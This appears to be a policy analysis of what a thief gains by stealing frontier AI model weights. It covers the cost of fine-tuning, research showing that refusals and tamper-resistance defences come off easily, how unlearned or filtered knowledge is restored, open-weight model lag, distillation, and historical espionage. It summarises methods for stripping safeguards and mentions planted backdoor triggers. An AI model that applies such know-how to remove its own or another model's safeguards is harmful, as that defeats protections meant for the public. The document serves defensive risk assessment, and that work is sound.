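| Fewest H200s that hold it | 8 | 37 | 73 |

Both methods also need memory for intermediate results, so a thief would need more chips than the table shows. But the 16 chips that run Large 4 comfortably could probably also train add-on weights for it, and would finish 27 chip-hours of work in under two hours. Updating every weight on 120 chips would take only a quarter of an hour, but the thief would first have to get 120 connected chips. Anyone who can run a stolen model therefore probably has enough chips for light fine-tuning.

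### Teaching the model a new skill

Teaching the model something it can't already do may cost far more. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the cost comes from the attempts. Suppose a thief has 250 hacking exercises and the model makes 1,000 attempts at each. The attempts would cost $625,000 in total if they are short and cost $2.50 each, as in the earlier example, or $5 million if they are long and cost $20 each. The thief also needs exercises with answers a computer can check, and experts to write them.

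OpenAI tried this kind of training on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the company's best internal training methods to try to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. At $3 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys about 333,000 chip-hours, some 12,000 times as many as the light fine-tuning above used. They did not report what their own training cost.

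Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its biology scores rose, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, although it roughly matched o3 in tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

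The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tests, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a command would take, which hacking practice did not fix.

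OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This suggests that extra training may add little to skills the developer has already trained hard. If so, the developer's test results for the model without refusals would be a reasonable first estimate of what the thief's model can do. But the evidence comes from a single model, and from a company deciding whether to release it. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated the danger, because their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try training the model on the biology documents they had filtered out. A state with years of records from its own hacking operations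 might do better. A stolen frontier model would also already be more capable than gpt-oss, so it could be dangerous even if fine-tuning added nothing.

### How easily refusals come off

The gpt-oss result agrees with earlier work. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which small training runs undid the refusal training of models such as Meta's Llama 2.

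Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TamperBench*, trying to remove the refusals from 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had special defences. They ran each attack with 40 different settings and rejected any result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by more than 10 percent. A grading program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The most effective attack on each model scored at least 0.74.

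Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, did no better. They scored 0.88 and 0.93, about as high as their 8-billion-weight relatives or higher. Hossain and colleagues also found that training add-on weights worked almost as well (average score 0.81) as updating every weight (0.82), so a thief would lose little by training add-on weights, which takes less memory.

*Illusory Safety* (2025) makes the same point about more capable models. It reports that testers removed the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, then a leading open-weight model, without reducing the quality of its answers. The same weakness appeared in closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune. If paying customers can already remove a closed model's refusals this way, stealing the weights helps an attacker less than it seems to, though the developer still monitors those customers.

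These results show that a thief can remove a model's refusals without greatly reducing its general ability, though a careless thief could do serious damage. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their 10 percent limit and aimed only for harmful answers, one model's exam score fell from 59 to 18 percent. The model complied with dangerous requests but was probably too damaged to help much with them. Even a loss within the limit could matter in long hacking tasks, where small errors add up, but Hossain and colleagues did not test such tasks.

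The thief may not need to remove any safeguards if the stolen model is a "helpful-only" version, meaning one that doesn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with such a version of o3. A developer that keeps these versions for testing needs to know whether the thief reached a server that held one. The thief may also be able to use the ordinary version as it is, if it rarely refuses the kind of work the thief wants. The ordinary version of o3, for example, refused only 0.7 percent of the time in the hacking tests.

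### Defences against further training

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Some defences aim to stop the model from learning to give harmful answers, while others aim to ruin its general abilities if anyone trains it to do so. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and tested six of them on four models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran the same attack at three training speeds, for 72 runs in all, and kept training well past the point where many earlier tests stopped.

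Every run made the model more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by between 0.02 and 0.52, with an average of 0.37. At the highest training speed, the six defended versions of one model, Llama-3.1, finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528. By the formula above, each run should take no more than about 40 minutes on a single H200, or under two hours if it were as inefficient as the runs by O'Brien and colleagues.

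Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to how researchers build these defences. A developer may train the model to withstand small changes to its weights, or a short simulated attack. If the thief trains it for longer, the weights move outside the protected range and the defence stops working. The thief can decide how long to train after the theft, when the developer can no longer change the defence.

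Two results were better for the defenders. One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr throughout the attack, but it had lowered the model's general test score from 66.4 to 42.5 percent before the attack began. A company selling a frontier model would probably not accept that loss. On Qwen3-8B, the same defence let harmfulness rise somewhat, but the model's general score fell from 45.5 to 25.5 percent, leaving the attacker with a much less useful model. Each run used a single random seed and the same training data, and a thief who varied the attack might avoid this damage.

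Defences that work by slowing training down also face a theoretical objection. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence and proves that it slows ordinary training. It also proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the original speed, but that doing so proportionally increases the model's size. The thief would then need more memory, which would hinder a criminal group more than a state.

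### Knowledge the model never had

Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, so a thief only has to change the model's behavior to undo it. If the developer kept the knowledge out of the training data, the thief needs a source for the missing facts and has to train the model on them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. In the strictest version, the researchers removed 8 to 9 percent of the training documents because they contained terms linked to biological threats. To avoid using dangerous material, they tested the models on related but harmless questions. The filtered models did no better than guessing in one of the two test formats, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of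 relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

Developers can also try to make a finished model forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning, but this is much easier to reverse. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) compared the methods on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. It measured how much biology text each version needed to reach the level of an ordinary model.

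| How the developer removed biology | Text needed to restore it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Confining biology to certain weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

Shilov and colleagues developed the last method. It could complicate a damage assessment, because the developer has a complete model until it deletes those weights. If the developer kept the complete version, perhaps for trusted customers, the thief may have taken that version and have nothing to restore.

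Work by Rathi and Radford suggests that filtering is more effective in larger models. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the gap grew with size. In their tests, filtering was also ten times as robust against hostile fine-tuning as unlearning was. If the trend continues, a filtered frontier model could be far weaker in the forbidden subject than any model they tested. But the factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned in training, not how much a thief would have to spend to teach it the subject.

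Shilov and colleagues, however, point out that no filter catches everything and that larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might be enough to teach a frontier model something dangerous. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can work with imperfect labels if the training run is large enough, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a frontier-size model.

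### The thief can keep training

The cost of computing power won't prevent a thief from restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. By the earlier formula, training a model with 49 billion active weights on 300 million tokens would cost about $245, and using a hundred times as much text would cost about $24,500. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more.

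They think good training data may be harder to get. They cite an estimate of more than $200,000 for assembling the documents and test questions from which they drew their own harmless material. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble, since few people have the expertise and many of those who do would refuse to help. A state weapons laboratory has such people, but it also already has much of the knowledge it would be teaching the model, so it would mostly gain speed and convenience for its own staff.

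A thief can also put the relevant documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An additional defence prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. The researchers think such help may be limited, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. This argument is more convincing for a small model answering exam questions than for a frontier model, which might combine hundreds of papers that a novice could find but not understand.

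An assessor should also ask how thoroughly the developer filtered the training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were still similar to those of o4-mini, which was trained on the full collections. A developer's statement that it "filtered" the data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because hacking skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

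### What to assume about each safeguard

The evidence supports different assumptions for different thieves. The table assumes that each thief can already run the model.

| Safeguard | Criminal group | AI company | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, monitoring, rate limits, bans | Gone at once | Gone at once | Gone at once |
| Refusals | Gone, possibly with some loss of ability | Gone, with little loss | Gone, with little loss |
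| Defences against fine-tuning | May delay the group or spoil its copy | A short delay | A short delay |
| Unlearned knowledge | Probably recoverable from public text | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Filtered knowledge | Probably still missing, apart from what public documents supply | Recoverable if it hires experts | Recoverable if it has experts and documents |

Many thieves have no reason to remove a model's safeguards. A company that wants help with programming, for example, can mostly use the model as it is. Banerjee's informal blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists other motives, including surveillance, weapons development, selling the model to another state and publishing it for ideological reasons. If the thief sells or publishes the weights, the damage also depends on what other people do with them. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models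 are already public. If a stolen model also became public, one skilled person could remove its refusals and share the result, and a criminal group would only need to download it.

The entries for refusals are the most reliable, because the results agree across open-weight models of up to 120 billion weights, DeepSeek-R1 and closed models sold by leading developers. Zloczower and colleagues tested defences against fine-tuning on models of at most 8 billion weights, and Hossain and colleagues tested them only on models of similar size. The evidence that filtered knowledge stays missing comes from models of at most 6.9 billion weights, apart from the gpt-oss comparison, which was less encouraging. An assessor shouldn't rely on filtering to rule out a serious harm unless the developer has tested the filtering on the stolen model itself.

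Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring both harmfulness and general ability as an attack continues, since a defence that holds under a short attack may fail under a longer one. A developer could run such an attack on its own copy of the model, using the kind of documents the thief is likely to have, and stop only when the cost exceeds what the thief could plausibly spend. A state might spend millions of dollars on training, so the developer would have to start well before any theft to have results in time.

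## What the stolen model adds to a particular thief's abilities

A thief may gain little from a working, unrestricted copy of a model if it could already get something nearly as good. To estimate the added capability, an assessor subtracts what the thief could do with its best alternative from what it can do with the stolen model. Both estimates have to be for the same thief, with the same chips, staff and time. For a criminal group, the alternative is usually an open-weight model, or a paid account with a leading developer if the group can avoid attracting attention. Lohn told the commission that a Chinese attacker had linked about twenty AI models to attack real organisations, and had used Anthropic's models to do so. Stolen copies of those models would have freed the attacker from monitoring and bans, but would have been no more capable than the models it was already using.

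### How far behind the free models are

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Government tests from that summer give similar figures for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June. The table combines AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* with *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

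| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
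| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A test of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, partly answered that in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The flaws were in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate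 back in focus*). Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April to write such exploits could have used a free model four months later that succeeded about nine-tenths as often.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own best hacking models, so it has reasons to emphasise the danger of a freely available one. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded in November that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

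The gap is wider on longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer closed model, had completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment. The article also cites a CAISI estimate that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems. A four-month lag can evidently make almost no difference on one task and a large difference on another. An assessor can use the lag to judge roughly how long an advantage might last, but needs test results to judge its size.

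### What a thief may already have learned from the model

A thief may have copied some of the model's abilities before stealing it, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, but in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models without permission (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this distillation was the core of how they developed models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026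 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason step by step.

The advisory says that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but its summary gives no figures. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but an assessor would need to know which ones.

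In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek had already said that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added these answers intentionally. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai defended GLM-5.3 by describing several layers of safeguards and arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools.

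If the accusations are right, distillation reduces the damage from a later theft, because the thief already has part of what the model can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that this part can be small. The advisory says that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 could not manage the hardest levels of exploit development, and its headline suggests distillation as a possible reason.

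One explanation is that the safeguards on Anthropic's served model blocked the relevant requests, so Moonshot had few examples of advanced hacking to copy. Another is that Moonshot had only about five weeks to collect the data and train on it, since Anthropic published Fable 5's safety report on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Neither limit would apply to a thief with the weights.

A thief with the weights can also distil the model more effectively than a customer. The agencies recommend that developers vary their models' answers, limit the reasoning they show and quietly redirect suspicious customers to weaker models, but none of this affects a stolen copy. A customer usually sees only the tokens the model outputs, while the thief can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary at each step, which is much more information for training another model. The 16 chips in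 the earlier example, running 24 sessions at 28 tokens a second each, would generate about 58 million tokens a day, or a billion in 17 days. For an AI company that already makes its own models, distillation could be the most valuable use of the copy.

### Using the developer's tests as evidence

The developer has usually tested the stolen model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An assessor can use those results to estimate what the thief could do with the model, after checking how closely the tests resemble the thief's situation.

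Test results from a model with safeguards can be almost useless for judging what a thief could do with it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. A Claude model could therefore score close to zero on a hacking test because it refused every request, yet be far more capable once a thief removed the refusals. Open-weight models rarely have this problem. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again.

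The token budget affects how models compare as well as how they score. AISI allowed each attempt 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the networks. A thief who can run only short attempts may lose little by using GLM-5.2, which is free, instead of the stolen model. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

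Agent software can also distort the comparison. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A criminal group that has spent a year building tools around a free model may get better results from it than AISI did, and would have to adapt those tools to the stolen model before gaining anything. If the developer tunes the agent software for its own model but not for the free one, it will overstate what the theft added.

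Some high scores come partly from memory. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code despite instructions not to. The Chrome test uses 41 flaws that researchers found after 2023, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. Tests with unknown flaws avoid this problem. Kumari describes a session in which GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several new flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

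Subtracting one model's score from another's adds uncertainty, because each score has its own error. Mythos Preview's success rate in the Chrome test was 13.7 percent and GLM-5.3's was 12.2 percent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would run from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. An assessor could conclude that the difference is small, but couldn't tell whether the stolen model is better.

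### Cyber operations

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, after Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released two months later, stalled at around step 11 of the 32-step corporate network attack.

The value of this difference depends on the thief's own skill. A criminal whose attack stops at step 11 gets nothing if the valuable data is at step 32. A model that can finish the attack may let a group without skilled hackers succeed where it would have failed. A state's hackers could take over from the free model at step 12 and finish the attack themselves, so a better model would mostly save them time, which they could spend on other targets. Lohn thinks AI could substantially increase the number of targets China can pursue, though he called this risk "more hypothetical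 than realized".

The stolen model adds less when an attack is easy. At advertised prices, the tasks that both models solved every time cost AISI $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Prices are only a rough guide to a thief's costs, but a group attacking poorly protected companies would probably choose the cheaper model. Criminals already have other good options. Lohn points out that attackers can study a software update to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. In an Anthropic test that Kumari describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 similarly used public information about two known flaws to build a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

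The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a free hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Damage of this kind is part of the baseline, so an assessor shouldn't attribute it to a theft.

Criminal groups also need to choose victims, move through the victims' networks and collect the money. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most criminals back, and that privately run agents could transform their work by helping with many tasks at once. A simple calculation supports him if the stages happen one after another. With five four-hour stages, halving one cuts the total from 20 hours to 18, while halving all five cuts it to 10. But Saxe is describing GLM-5.2, which is free. If it already provides most of this help, a stolen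 model adds help only with the stages that GLM-5.2 handles badly.

Persistence is another ability that free models already have. Defenders usually rely on several layers of protection because an intruder is unlikely to get through all of them. If each of five layers stops nine attempts in ten, an intruder with one attempt at each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through all five. With 20 independent attempts at each layer, the chance rises to about 52 percent. Lohn warns that layered defences break down against an AI that keeps probing for holes. A free model can already do this, so the stolen one adds something only where getting through a layer takes more skill than the free one has.

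AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real security team might notice the intruder after the third failed attempt. Detection would make both models less successful, but a more capable model that needs fewer attempts might lose less. The published results don't show whether the gap between the models would narrow or widen.

### Biological weapons

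Laboratory work is likely to be the bottleneck for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps with this work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

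In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the full workflow, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

These percentages represent nine people who finished the workflow, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice on why an experiment failed. But the trial compared AI with no AI, whereas a thief in late 2026 could use a recent open-weight model without stealing anything, which should make the difference smaller.

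A state laboratory or a well-funded group already has people who can do the practical work. It is more likely to lack specialist advice, such as which of several designs will probably fail. Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The reported uplift is compatible with the trial, because people with laboratory skills can make better use of expert advice than novices can.

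An assessor would still need to find out how much of that uplift a free model could provide. OpenAI's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss roughly matched the closed model o3 in external biology tests. If the developer measured Mythos 5 only against experts working without AI, the result would be an upper limit on what the theft added.

### Surveillance

A government needs data before it can monitor its population. Lohn says China buys data from vendors and intercepts it as it passes through Chinese telecommunications equipment, and such a state already has far more text than its officials can read. Monitoring mostly means sorting huge numbers of short messages, so a model that is cheap to run suits the task better than a highly capable one.

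A better model could still reduce the work for human analysts. In a hypothetical case, a government collects 10 million messages a day, of which 100 matter to it. A model that wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 100,000 false alarms a day. If an analyst can check 500 a day, the government needs 200 analysts. A stolen model that halves the false alarms would reduce that to 100. But the government might get the same improvement by fine-tuning a free model on messages its analysts have already checked, and a frontier model may cost too much to run on every message.

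Criminals could use similar methods for blackmail. Lohn describes a new kind of target, "memory palaces", in which people store verbatim records of their conversations for an AI to consult. Criminals who copy these records can search them for secrets with any competent model. Stealing the records is harder, so a stolen frontier model would help mainly if it made that theft easier.

### Faster AI research

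Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that its developer uses internally and that greatly speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast. A country that is behind steals the model, gets the same speed-up, and could then take the lead. He considers an unreleased model without this ability much less valuable.

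The thief's AI research might not speed up by the full factor of five, because it also involves running experiments on chips. Suppose half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments and the other half to work that the stolen model makes five times as fast. The project would finish only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/5), or 1.67, times as fast. If the thief's own model already makes the same work three times as fast, the thief's projects run 1.5 times as fast before the theft, and the stolen model speeds them up by a further 11 percent.

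A thief with fewer chips than the developer would wait longer for its experiments to finish. An assessor should ask which stages of research the stolen model accelerates, and whether the thief is short of researchers or of computing power. A company with many chips and few experienced researchers would gain the most.

Banerjee also thinks a thief could learn how the developer built the model by questioning it, if the developer had trained it on internal documents. A commenter on his post doubted that developers put such information in the training data. The developer can check its records to see whether it did, and could question its own copy of the model to see what a thief could learn.

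### Hosting and resale

Banerjee expects that a thief who sold access to the stolen model would lose money. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were unreleased and offered the best performance for its price, the developer could still undercut the thief by releasing its own best model. Banerjee assumes it would do so, although he notes that corporate bureaucracy might delay the release.

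His argument works less well for China. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers already sell at prices American companies struggle to match, while state funds and subsidised computing help them bear heavy losses. A Chinese company might be able to host a stolen model cheaply, but it would risk exposure. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then enter the phrase into a suspicious service. A company that used the stolen model to improve its own models would be harder to catch and could sell them under its own name.

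Banerjee estimates that reselling the stolen model to another government might bring in more than $100 million, but he doubts that the buyer would get good value. If a free model is only a couple of months behind, the buyer is paying for a short lead. He expects interest only from countries competing to build the most advanced AI. This may be too narrow, since a government could also want a model for attacking its neighbours' networks. Such a government might pay a high price if it had no skilled hackers and no free model could complete the attacks it wanted.

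### Whether China would trust a stolen model

Lohn describes China's incentives to steal American AI as mixed. Leading models now offer a tactical advantage in hacking, and because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, China would have to steal the model to find out what it can do. Theft could also help Chinese companies and weaken American ones in world markets. But China blocks American AI services, and the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the American AI chips Washington had agreed to sell it.

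Lohn suggests two reasons. One is that a foreign supplier could cut China off in a crisis, which would not apply to a stolen copy. The other, which would still apply, is that a model may reflect its developer's views or contain hidden triggers. He cites research showing that someone can plant a trigger in a model with just 250 documents. He also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an American model would do the same to them.

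This distrust should affect some uses more than others. An intelligence service can run a stolen model on isolated machines, aim it at foreign networks and accept that it may sometimes fail. Using the model to write software for Chinese ministries would be much riskier, because a hidden flaw could expose them for years. If an AI company trained its own model on the stolen model's outputs, it might also copy some of the stolen model's behaviors without noticing. An assessor could therefore judge that the model is fairly likely to be used for hacking and less likely to be used inside the government.

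Lohn says China is "certainly taking active steps to acquire the technology", and doesn't claim that distrust will prevent theft. If the American agencies are right about the distillation campaigns, Chinese companies are also willing to build on the outputs of American models despite the risk.

### Three thieves compared

The next table gives rough judgements for a stolen model a few months ahead of the best free one, assuming each thief can run the stolen model and has removed its refusals.

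| Use | Criminal group | AI company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Large for difficult attacks if the group lacks skilled hackers, small for easy ones. Evidence: AISI's tests, without active defenders | Small, unless it works for a government. Evidence: none direct | Moderate, mainly more targets at once. Evidence: AISI's tests and Lohn's testimony |
| Biological weapons | Probably small for novices. Evidence: Hong and colleagues' trial, with older models | None for its normal business. Evidence: none direct | Possibly significant for an existing programme. Evidence: Anthropic's statement on Mythos 5, with the comparison to free models unsettled |
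| Surveillance | Small, since stolen data is harder to get than a model. Evidence: reasoning only | Small, unless it supplies a government. Evidence: reasoning only | Small, mainly fewer analysts. Evidence: reasoning only |
| Faster AI research | None, unless it sells the model. Evidence: reasoning only | Large if the model is unreleased, speeds up research and the company has enough chips. Evidence: Banerjee's argument, which nobody has tested | As for the company, if the state shares the model with its developers. Evidence: Banerjee's argument, though Lohn doubts that China has the same goals |
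| Commercial sale | Possibly one large payment, if it finds a buyer. Evidence: Banerjee's estimate | Small from hosting, larger from improving its own models. Evidence: the distillation advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI, which concerns outputs rather than weights | Small, with a diplomatic cost if others find out. Evidence: Banerjee's argument |

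## What stolen secrets gave their takers in earlier cases

Thefts of other secrets are much better documented than thefts of model weights, and historians and officials have had years to work out what the takers gained. Three of the cases below involve weapon designs and one involves hacking tools, so each only partly resembles a theft of weights.

### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1942. He worked on Britain's wartime atomic research and then on the American bomb, in New York and at the Los Alamos laboratory. In September 1945 he told a courier how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, the two materials that can fuel a bomb, and described ideas for better designs, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The production figures would have helped Soviet officials estimate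 how many bombs the Americans could build. The next month Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb for his scientists to copy. They tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, 46 months after he received the plan.

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative estimate. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. If Dean was right, the espionage cut the time from late 1945 to the first Soviet test by 21 to 34 percent.

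Frank Close, one of Fuchs's biographers, judges that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the whole Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. The information could have been that important and still have saved only as much time as Dean estimates, because a bomb design doesn't supply the plutonium. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and build plants to extract the plutonium. Holloway reports that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought the uranium that Soviet teams found in Germany had saved about a year on the first production reactor, which matches Dean's lower estimate of the time Fuchs saved.

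The time needed to produce materials limits how much time a stolen design can save. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet physicists would have needed six years to design a bomb on their own, while the mines and reactors would have needed four years to supply the plutonium. A perfect stolen design would have saved at most two years, because the bomb couldn't be finished until the plutonium was ready.

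The governments that lost the secrets began to assess the damage late. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5, Britain's security service, watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1949 MI5 learned that someone in the British team had passed documents to the Soviets in 1944, and it settled on Fuchs and his mentor, Rudolf Peierls, as the main suspects. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes the confession as partial and says he consistently refused to discuss some of his spying. Dean therefore probably estimated the secrets' effect from an incomplete list.

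Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published its own report on Soviet atomic espionage in April 1951. The committee considered Fuchs the most damaging spy "in the history of nations", according to Time's *SPIES*. That ranking is much less useful to a defence planner than Dean's figure of one to two years, however uncertain.

Dean also had to judge what the Soviet Union could have done without Fuchs, and American analysts had recently got that badly wrong. In July 1949, they thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Judged against that forecast, the spying would have appeared to save the Soviets nearly four years. If it really saved one to two years, the other two or three reflected the analysts' underestimate of Soviet science and industry. An assessor who underrated the thief's own models would exaggerate the damage from stolen weights in the same way.

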